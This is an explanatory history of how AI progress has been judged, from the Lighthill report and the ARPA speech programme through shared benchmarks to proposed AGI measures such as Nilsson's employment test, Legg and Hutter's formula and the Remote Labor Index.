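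Lighthill compared the results in each category with what researchers had expected in 1950 and 1960, and found them disappointing in every case. In category A, he thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and he cited the American committee's verdict on machine translation. Meanwhile, engineers using conventional methods had built an automatic landing system for aircraft that met regulators' demand for a failure rate below one in ten million. In category B, chess programs played like good club players, and masters beat them easily.

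James Lighthill thought AI researchers were still making exaggerated promises. In 1972, scientists he respected had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

His case against category B ran roughly as follows:

1. Work in A and C has clear aims, but A has more in common with engineering, and C with biology and psychology, than they have with each other.
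2. AI is therefore a single subject only if B connects them, and the main reason to pay for B is what it contributes to A and C.
3. General problem-solving programs have failed because of the combinatorial explosion. The programs that work depend on detailed human knowledge of one narrow subject.
4. So B has not made the connection, and there is little reason to fund AI as a unified field.

Lighthill admired SHRDLU but did not count it as an exception. He thought it was mainly valuable to the psychology of language, and that the amount of computing it needed to handle a table of blocks was a discouraging sign for larger subjects.

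Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that wild forecasts have no bearing on the merit of what researchers have achieved. This is true of existing results, since overpromising doesn't make a good search method worse. But a council deciding whether to pay for ten more years of research has to rely on forecasts, and it should trust people less if their earlier forecasts failed.

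Lighthill's case against category B rests mostly on the second step, that B's value lies in helping A and C. Broken promises can't explain why he treated the categories so differently, since by his own account A and C had disappointed too, and he still recommended them.

Lighthill's own forecasts for the next 25 years were fairly accurate. He expected AI to break up into specialities closely tied to their applications, which describes much of the field in the 1990s. He also reported a general view that nobody would build a broad system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge before 2000, and nobody did. He was too pessimistic about machines reading handwriting, which he thought "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on handwritten cheques.

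### The case for a separate subject

Several of the replies attacked the second step. Sutherland said that B should stand for basic research, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. Michie compared experimental robots to wind tunnels. Aircraft engineers and biologists who study birds can both learn from wind tunnels, but the theory of aerodynamics connects their subjects. Michie hoped for a similar theory of intelligence, though he admitted that it was still primitive.

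McCarthy made the fullest version of this argument in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He thought Lighthill had left out the field's main scientific work, the study of information and problem solving independently of any application and of how animals solve problems. All intelligent agents face a world in which objects move, actions have partly known effects and information is incomplete. The way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Researchers can therefore find out by experiment what a class of problems requires.

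McCarthy took an example from Lighthill's survey, where Lighthill had written that the human knowledge in a chess program lies in the formula that scores positions. The first chess programmers had assumed the same, but experiments showed that a program's choice of which lines to examine mattered even more. This was a discovery about problem solving, though it had no practical use and did not explain the brain.

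He also thought the landing system was an unfair comparison, because it got the aircraft's exact position from radio signals and people had already cleared the runway. An aircraft that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid cows would need AI methods.

Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on theoretical psychology at Edinburgh, accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology and thought its main justification was what it could reveal about human thought. But he wanted research on the mind's software as well as the brain's hardware. A psychologist who writes a theory as a program has to state it precisely, and faults show up as soon as the program runs. He suggested "cognitive science" as a name for this work. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly sided with Lighthill and pointed out that several ideas credited to AI had come from elsewhere in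 computing.

McCarthy and the others gave a good answer to the claim that B is worthwhile only if it helps A and C. They did much less to show that B was going well. McCarthy himself called AI "only moderately successful" and criticised inventors of general schemes such as GPS for publishing predictions that failed. About ten years before his message to the AAAI, he was already complaining of "look ma, no hands" papers. One of his examples was a newsletter that printed the scores of computer chess games without explaining why the programs had missed good moves.

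Their answer also gave the council little to judge progress by. Michie wanted researchers to choose their own problems and the council to judge the work by whether it advanced programming. McCarthy had bet £250 that computer chess would improve enough by 1978, a bet he later lost, but he saw no way to set a deadline for the field as a whole to solve the underlying problem.

### What the Lighthill report caused

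The usual account is that Lighthill's report destroyed British confidence in AI for almost a decade, until a review in 1982 led to new money under the government's Alvey programme. In 2020, the historian Jon Agar argued that Lighthill was applying to AI a belief he had held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also showed that the council had steered the supposedly independent review from an early stage. This suggests that the report partly resulted from doubts the council already had, and that some cuts might have come without it.

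There were other causes. Senior researchers at Edinburgh had fallen out, which weakened the largest British group. In the United States, where Lighthill had no authority, Congress was pressing ARPA to fund work of direct military use. The historian Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s, partly because membership of the main American group for AI researchers grew quickly during those years.

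The British funding cuts are therefore poor evidence that AI research had stalled. Anyone who cites them alongside Lighthill's opinion is probably counting much the same opinion twice.

### A number for speech

In 1969 Pierce wrote that speech recognition attracted money for the same reasons as schemes to turn water into gasoline. Two years later ARPA nevertheless started a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research. A study group under Allen Newell had already set targets that defined what would count as success.

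Carnegie Mellon produced the two best programs, Harpy and Hearsay-II. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, give the targets and the results of September 1976:

| Target | Harpy | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous speech from many cooperative speakers | 184 sentences from three men and two women | 22 sentences from one man |
| A quiet room, a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker | A computer room, a close microphone and 20 training sentences per speaker | The same |
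| 1,000 words, with an artificial grammar and a restricted task | 1,011 words, for finding documents | The same |
| Less than 10% error in meaning | 5% | 9%, or 26% with a looser grammar |
| About 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | 28 million | 85 million |

An answer had the right meaning if it led to the same database query as the correct words. Two other systems, from the companies BBN and SDC, got the meaning wrong 56% and 76% of the time, but they worked on different tasks with looser grammars.

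Harpy clearly passed. It made about nine errors in 184 sentences, and a program with a true error rate of 10% would have only about a 1% chance of making so few. Hearsay-II's 9% is much less certain because it is based on two errors in only 22 sentences. Even a program with a true error rate of 20% would have about a 15% chance of doing that well.

### How Harpy passed

*The Harpy speech recognition system*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis, explains that the design came from comparing two earlier programs to see which of their features mattered. One was Hearsay-I, which stored its knowledge as procedures. The other was Dragon, which stored it as a network of states with probabilities for moving between them. Harpy kept the network and dropped those probabilities. It worked like this:

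1. Before anybody spoke, a program turned the grammar into a network of words in which each path was a permitted sentence.
2. It replaced each word with its possible pronunciations and adjusted the sounds where words met. The full network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to prepare.
3. When somebody spoke, Harpy cut the sound into short segments. It compared each segment with the sounds that could come next on each path it was following, and added the result to that path's score.
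4. It dropped any path whose score was too far below the best one, and at the end chose the path with the highest score.

If three paths have scores of 90, 85 and 40, and Harpy drops any path more than 20 points behind the leader, it keeps the first two. The second can then still overtake the first if later sounds fit it better. When many paths have similar scores, Harpy keeps more of them and slows down. On average it checked only about 3% of the network.

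Hearsay-II was closer to what many AI researchers thought intelligence would require. Separate programs for syllables, words and phrases wrote hypotheses on a shared "blackboard", where the other programs could use them, and a scheduler decided which to pursue. This took time, so Hearsay-II had to abandon possibilities earlier and sometimes discarded the right one.

Erman and colleagues also attributed Harpy's better score to its better rules for how sounds change between words and to the extra time its builders had spent tuning it. Neither reason has much to do with the basic design, so the contest did not show how much of the difference came from the network.

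### Whether the grammar made it too easy

Harpy's grammar allowed an average of about 33 possible next words after each word, so a seven-word sentence had roughly 33⁷, or 43 billion, possibilities. If any of the 1,000 words could have come next, there would have been 1,000⁷, or 10²¹, which is over 20 billion times as many. Harpy also could not recognise a sentence outside its grammar. If a speaker used a natural phrase that the grammar left out, the program had to interpret it as something else.

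In one experiment, Hearsay-II got the meaning of two sentences out of 34 wrong with a 250-word vocabulary and a tight grammar. It got four wrong when the researchers increased the vocabulary to 1,011 words and kept a tight grammar, and seven wrong when they kept the 250 words and loosened the grammar. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the grammar affected accuracy more than the size of the vocabulary, which was the figure in ARPA's target.

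Harpy's defenders had a strong argument that ARPA could not reasonably complain about the system's artificial grammar and restricted task, because the targets expressly allowed both. Human listeners also use their expectations about what somebody will say. But the study group had fixed the number of words without fixing how many could follow at each point in a sentence, so a team could make the task much easier and still meet the target. Harpy met the target as written, but this was only weak evidence that it could handle ordinary speech.

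ARPA's speech programme ran for its full five years, but ARPA then declined to pay for the second programme that researchers had hoped for. The full run contradicts a popular story that ARPA cancelled the work in 1974 because it felt cheated when it found that speakers had to use a set word order.

Erman and colleagues doubted that Harpy's network could grow to cover richer kinds of language, but they noted that computer memory was getting cheaper, which might make larger networks practical. The point about memory turned out to be more important. Harpy, which had scored better than Hearsay-II, was also closer to the method that lasted. Later speech recognisers, like Harpy, searched networks by dropping the weakest paths, though they brought back probabilities like Dragon's and learned them from recordings. Hearsay-II's blackboard spread to other AI programs, such as those for planning and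 interpreting images, but most speech researchers abandoned it.

### Shared tests

The systems of 1976 were hard to compare because they had different tasks, speakers and grammars. A shared test removes this difficulty by giving rival systems the same data and scoring. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, credits Charles Wayne, a manager at DARPA, with using shared tests to restart American funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s. A government standards laboratory distributed recordings for training, held back others for the test and scored every team's results the same way.

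The usual score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If somebody says "show me the new ships" and the program prints "show the two new chips", it has missed "me", added "two" and got "ships" wrong, for an error rate of 3/5, or 60%. The measure gives all words equal weight, so mistaking "five" for "nine" raises the rate by the same amount as mistaking "a" for "the".

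One of the first tests consisted of questions about naval ships and had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, like ARPA's old target. In 1988 Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon program by Kai-Fu Lee, recognised 96% of the words from people it had never heard before, using a grammar that left the equivalent of about 20 equally likely next words. Lee also reported that Sphinx got 94% when the grammar left about 60, and 71% with no grammar. This kind of difference couldn't be seen from Harpy's single score. Over the next decade the organisers moved on to harder tests, first with newspaper articles read aloud and then with telephone conversations.

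Sphinx used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a series of unseen states, each roughly corresponding to part of a sound. The models learn from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. Shared tests suited such methods well because the organisers supplied the training recordings, and a team could adjust its program to reduce the same error rate that the judges would use. Rivals could also see which method had won and adopt it before the next test.

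The historian Xiaochang Li traces the statistical approach back further, to a speech group at IBM that stopped trying to imitate how people understand speech in the 1970s and treated recognition as a problem of finding patterns in data. One of its members, Robert Mercer, said in 1985 that "there is no data like more data". IBM's work began well before Wayne's tests, which helped statistical speech recognition spread by making its advantage hard to dispute. However, a test that supplies thousands of recordings can't show how well a method would work where examples are scarce.

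At the Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987, programs read naval messages and later news stories. In the 1991 and 1992 tests, they had to fill in a form for each terrorist attack in Latin America reported in the stories, with entries such as the date, place and victims. Judges measured recall, the share of the correct entries that a program found, and precision, the share of its own entries that were correct.

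In the 1991 test, the research institute SRI entered a program that tried to work out the full meaning of each story and needed 36 hours for 100 of them. For 1992 it wrote a much simpler one called FASTUS, which looked for patterns such as a word for killing followed by a person's name. FASTUS took about twelve minutes, and its recall of 44% and precision of 55% were among the best. Its developers said that it extracted information and did not understand the text. Its patterns were written by hand, as were those of most strong entries in those years. In both speech and reading, shared tests favoured whatever raised the score, even if it abandoned the original idea of understanding, and this was not always statistical learning.

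A score also doesn't show why a program won. Cohen worried that shared tests would produce more results without more hypotheses, though teams could run ablations on a common task to find out what made a program work. Small differences between scores could also be luck. Suppose 20 teams enter equally good programs, each with a true error rate of 10%, and the test has 1,000 words. Even if errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically have a measured error rate of about 8%, and its builders may think they have found a better method.

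In the 2012 image recognition contest, programs had to sort about 100,000 test photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. A neural network with many layers, from the University of Toronto, was wrong 15% of the time, while the best entry from any other team was wrong 26% of the time. The result left no doubt that the network was much better at sorting photographs, but each program had only one task, so the contest could not show whether training similar networks would soon improve speech recognition and translation too.

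## Tests for being part of the way to human level

Researchers could measure progress in the image recognition contest because they agreed on the task and the scoring. They have never agreed on how to score a system that is meant to do everything a person can but so far does only some of it. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2014) surveyed the proposed measures and concluded that testing whether a machine has reached human level may be fairly straightforward, but that measures of partial progress remain controversial.

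Partial progress toward human-level AI is hard to measure mainly because, as Goertzel pointed out in 2011, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each task. The weights don't matter for a machine that gets 100% on every task, since it gets 100% overall whatever they are. But a machine that writes as well as people do and can't pick up a cup scores 90% if language counts for nine tenths of the total, and 10% if language counts for one tenth. Between 2005 and 2012, researchers tried basing the weights on the labour market, child development and mathematics.

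### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress toward passing. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the main passage. Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner and housekeeping cleaner.

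*What is AGI?* (2013), published by Yudkowsky's institute under its later name, MIRI, points out that Nilsson later relaxed the test to require only that machines have the potential to automate a job, whether or not employers actually replace anyone. This change is sensible because employers also consider wages, laws and customers' preferences, which have little to do with how intelligent a machine is.

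Testing machines by the fraction of jobs they can do covers a very wide range of abilities, and employers already have standards for acceptable work. But the fraction depends heavily on whether one counts jobs or tasks. If every job consists of ten tasks and a machine must do all ten, a machine that can do a random half of all tasks can do only 0.5¹⁰ of the jobs, or about one in a thousand. At 90% of tasks it can do 35% of jobs, and at 99% it can do 90%. Steady progress on tasks would look like decades of failure followed by sudden success if one counted only jobs. The list of jobs also has to stay fixed. If jobs drop off the list once machines take them over, the fraction could stay near zero however much machines improve.

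Thousands of separate programs, each built for one job, could also pass the test. According to the abstract that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson instead wanted researchers to aim for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, starting from minimal, although extensive, built-in abilities. A judge who knew only the fraction of jobs that machines could do couldn't tell such a system from a large collection of narrow programs. The judge would also need to know how much work it took to add each job. Schank's thirty person-years on bank messages had been such a measure for one program.

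### A decathlon for toddlers

Passing Nilsson's test was a distant goal in 2005, so it gave a funder little to check in the next few years. DARPA tried a nearer target in its programme on Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), which was to produce agents that learn as people do. Mueller (2008), in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, describes the "cognitive decathlon" that he and others designed for it. The standard was a typical two-year-old, who can use two- or three-word sentences, find hidden objects, kick a ball and build a tower. The agent would have a robot body or a simulated one. Despite the name, there were about twenty tasks, in six groups:

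| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vision | Judge whether two objects are the same when one of them has been turned |
| Search and navigation | Find a red light in a room full of obstacles |
| Hand control and learning | Copy a movement, or handle an object with two hands |
| Knowledge | Recognise something from an earlier occasion |
| Language and concepts | Learn words for objects, properties, relations and actions |
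| Simple movement | Move the eyes, or reach for a target |

In one of the navigation tasks, the agent has to visit several lights by a short route. The number of possible orders grows so fast that ten lights allow more than 3.6 million. Adults typically find a route about 5% longer than the best one, and the time they need grows in proportion to the number of lights. The designers could therefore learn about an agent's method from its timing as well as its route.

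Mueller wanted one flexible system to do all the tasks, instead of special-purpose models "cobbled together". The decathlon tested component skills, and a separate set of more complex challenges tested whether an agent could combine them. At first an agent only had to be competent, but later it would also have to show the same broad patterns of performance as people. Matching human patterns suits a programme about brain-like systems, but it is less relevant to judging human-level AI, because there is no reason to mark a machine down for being unusually good at something.

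Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (August 2007) reported that DARPA's programme might lead to a Grand Challenge, a public contest between rival ways of building brain-like systems. But DARPA did not fund the later phases, and by then nobody had used the decathlon on an agent. Mueller announced in *The Cognitive Decathlon* (2010) that many of the tests were available in PEBL, a software package for running psychology experiments.

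A low score on the decathlon would be hard to interpret today, because AI need not develop a two-year-old's abilities on the way to human level. In 2023, GPT-4 could write a competent business letter, but it had no hands or eyes to move, so it would have failed whole groups of tasks that toddlers manage. Children learn to grasp objects long before they can write letters, and the designers could not have known that machines would learn these skills in the opposite order.

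### The AGI roadmap

A group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to plan a shared path to human-level AI, and Adams and colleagues published the result in 2012. They adopted Nilsson's goal as the final goal and used child development to describe progress toward it.

The map has two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided child development into four stages: learning to perceive and move, forming mental images and using language, reasoning logically about concrete things, and reasoning about hypothetical ones. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and from tools such as books. Full human-level intelligence is in the far corner, where both kinds of development are complete.

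Adams and colleagues then placed test scenarios on the map. They counted seven but described only six under separate headings, so the seventh is presumably Nilsson's test, which also appears on the map. The six are:

- learning to play many different video games, including some the developers have never seen, from the picture, sound and score alone;
- doing what young children do in a preschool, with a real or simulated body;
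- working through the school reading curriculum and taking the usual assessments;
- understanding a story or scene and retelling it in another form, such as turning a cartoon into words;
- studying in a real high school class through a virtual character;
- making coffee in a stranger's house.

The map sets milestones from birth to adulthood, but the group did not fix the order in which a system should acquire its abilities, because existing projects pursued them in very different orders. Researchers who worked on robots or deep learning often wanted perception and movement first, while those who used logic often found it easier to begin with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp. For the same reason, the group allowed researchers to skip abilities they had not reached yet. In the high school scenario, for example, hidden staff could handle speech and gesture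 recognition while the system learned the subject.

This was a reasonable way to get rival researchers to cooperate, but it made the map less useful to funders, who had to choose between the camps.

Adams and colleagues suggested a rough way to measure progress. They listed 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and proposed creating tasks for each area within each scenario. In one example task, Ben moves a ball from a red box to a blue one while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to work out where Sam will think the ball is. A team whose system did well in a quarter of the areas, across several scenarios, could claim interesting progress. Doing well in half would be very substantial progress, and doing well in 90% would mean the team had almost reached human-level AI.

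The last of these claims is the weakest. A team could leave the hardest areas until last, and then the remaining 10% might take longer than everything before it. Goertzel, who co-wrote the roadmap, had also argued in 2011 that an unfinished mind may be nearly useless. If he was right, a team might build most of a sound design and still score close to zero on this scale.

Adams and colleagues knew that developers could handle a long list of tasks with what they called a "big switch statement", a program that recognises each task and hands it to a specialist program. To discourage this, they proposed drawing the test setting from a broad class, such as preschools, without announcing which one. An engineer can prepare a system for a particular preschool, but preparing it for all of them is much harder unless the system can learn.

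Their first scenario was the first to produce a striking result. In 2015 DeepMind reported a program that learned 49 old Atari games from the screen and the score, and reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. The learning method was general across these games, but a separate copy learned each game from scratch, so each trained program could play only one.

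In 2016 Adams returned to the problem with Banavar and Campbell, two colleagues at IBM. *I-athlon* proposed a series of events covering several dimensions of intelligence, scored automatically and objectively where possible, so that small improvements would show.

### Coffee and a degree

The coffee test comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who predicted in a 2007 interview that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In the roadmap's version, the robot must knock, explain why it has come, find the kitchen and the coffee, work out how to use the equipment, and serve the coffee in another room. It may ask the householder questions but may not get physical help. Adams and colleagues thought that most ten-year-olds could do this after a little practice, and that programming every movement for every kitchen in advance would cost too much. Even if they were right about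 the cost, a robot could instead learn from recordings of thousands of kitchens and still be unable to do much else.

Goertzel suggested a harder test in 2012, which MIRI calls the robot college student test. A robot must enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as people and earn a degree. Attending the classes is important because an exam alone doesn't test whether the robot can learn from them. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023 after training on a vast amount of text, which showed that it had legal knowledge but not that it could have acquired that knowledge from three years of lectures. Both tests are pass-or-fail, so there is no measure of how close a failed robot came unless somebody scores the separate steps.

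### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on human jobs, children or kitchens. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

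Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E

The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, which may be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
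- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular simple computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

In one of their sample environments, two coins are tossed and the agent wins if it correctly predicts the number of heads. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Chess and office work can be represented the same way, as longer programs.

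Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A formula with fourth powers also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, and an intelligent person would choose the simpler rule. An agent that also prefers simpler rules will do well in simple environments, which count more toward its score.

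A toy case with two environments shows how strong the effect is. The simple environment has K = 3 and a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8. The complex one has K = 10 and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024. A specialist gets the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one. A generalist gets half the reward in the simple environment and a tenth in the complex one.

| Agent | From the simple environment | From the complex one | Total |
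|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 × 1/8 = 0 | 1 × 1/1024 ≈ 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Generalist | 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625 | 0.1 × 1/1024 ≈ 0.0001 | 0.0626 |

The generalist scores about 64 times as much, so the formula quantifies the old complaint about narrow systems. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess has a small weight in the formula and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments.

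The measure also gives very little credit for most of what people value. If the shortest program for some office job were 1,000 bits long (surely an underestimate), the job's weight in the score would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a paper on comparing agents, makes the general objection that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest.

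### Computing the score

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that a computer could exploit, although nobody can check a sequence for every such pattern. Instead, they check for many common patterns and accept that they may miss one. An approximate test of intelligence could work similarly.

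Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They avoided calculating Kolmogorov complexity (K) by generating programs at random. If a computer picks each bit by coin toss, a particular 3-bit program comes up one time in 8 and a particular 10-bit program one time in 1,024. Short programs therefore appear more often, so a plain average over the sample weights them roughly correctly. The programs used a tiny language with a handful of symbols, and Legg and Veness discarded any that ran for too long.

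Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 of these environments. They had designed the test so that an agent acting at random scored zero. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the learning agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness had expected, with the most sophisticated one first. That agent approximated AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which gets the highest possible score under the formula. Its success shows that the approximation worked, but it is weak evidence that the formula measures intelligence. The agent lost its lead in shorter trials because it learned slowly.

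A bigger problem for judging human-level AI is that nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would do much better than some existing learning algorithms. Legg and Veness mention another group's experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning program in small artificial environments. Legg and Veness suspected that those environments contained random patterns that suit algorithms. They may be right, but without a human score, a machine's result can't show how far the machine is from human level.

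### The choice of reference machine

The more serious objection is that a task's complexity, K, depends on the reference machine. A task that takes a long program on one computer may take a very short one on another that has a built-in command for it. Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But K is in the exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a task's weight by a factor of about a million.

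In the toy case, with a different machine, describing the complex environment might take 2 bits and the simple one 12, so their weights become 1/4 and 1/4096. The specialist now scores 0.25 and the generalist about 0.025, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

Eight years later Hutter helped to prove how bad this can get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine puts it as close as one likes to the top of the scale. This includes an agent that does nothing. Some other machine puts AIXI near the bottom. One of their constructions is simple:

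1. Find out which action AIXI takes first.
2. Define an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action, and full reward forever after any other.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight.
4. AIXI now scores no more than 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also considered these machines unnatural, and the usual reply is that a sensible researcher would never choose one. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require that the machine need only a short program to imitate some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly capable agents. Legg and Veness called the measure's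 dependence on this choice perhaps its most worrying problem. Their rankings survived minor changes to their reference machine, but it was the only one they had tried.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity, as a justification for the environments' weights.

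The formula shows why a system that excels at one narrow task can have little general intelligence. Someone still has to choose the weights, because they depend on the choice of reference machine. In 2023, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed levels of AGI based on how a system compares with skilled adults, with "competent" meaning at least as good as the median skilled adult.

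### Where the yardsticks stand now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) describes the closest test to Nilsson's in use today. The test uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer did, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reports success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

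| | Employment test | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What one counts | Whole jobs | Single projects |
| Kinds of work | All paid work, including cleaning | Freelance work on a computer |
| Who does the work | Any collection of machines | One agent at a time |

A score of 41.3% on the index does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 could do 41.3% of human jobs. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. Even if freelance projects were typical of those jobs, the model could do only about 15% of all jobs (41.3% of 37%). That estimate is still too high, because a job also involves dealing with colleagues and deciding what needs doing, and few employers would keep a designer whose clients rejected most of the work.

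One advantage of the index over Nilsson's fraction is that the same agent attempts every project. A few specialised tricks would not easily explain a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months over such varied work. The rise is strong evidence of partial progress toward doing computer work in general, though it is weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as housekeeping.

Hendrycks and colleagues based the scoring in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) on psychology. They define AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, and divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both scored 0% for storing new long-term memories.

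The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. Simpson and Twardy had already applied the model to machine tests in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, which checked DARPA's tasks against it and proposed extra tests for the gaps. Using the model makes testers less likely to overlook a major human ability. But abilities that go together in people may not do so in a machine, which can store more facts than any professor knows yet keep no memory of a conversation after it ends.

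The equal weights are also only a convention. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80%, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total alone, since a system that scored 90% but could not form new memories would be badly impaired. Their ten separate scores are more informative than the sum because a developer can use them to see what is missing, which isn't possible with Nilsson's fraction or the formula.

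In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement. People who use it disagree about what it means, so claims of progress toward it are hard to test. The label can also make a poorly justified research goal look like the obvious one. The group wants researchers to state more specific goals, pursue a greater variety of them, and let more people help choose them.

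Existing tests support the first part of this complaint. A language model can do well on the Remote Labor Index, fail half of a toddler's decathlon, and have no known score on Legg and Hutter's scale, so "halfway to AGI" means little without naming the test. But a funder or a government may still need to know how broad a system's abilities are, even if no single number can express it. The Remote Labor Index suggests that a test can answer a specific question, in this case about freelance projects, and still reveal something about breadth.
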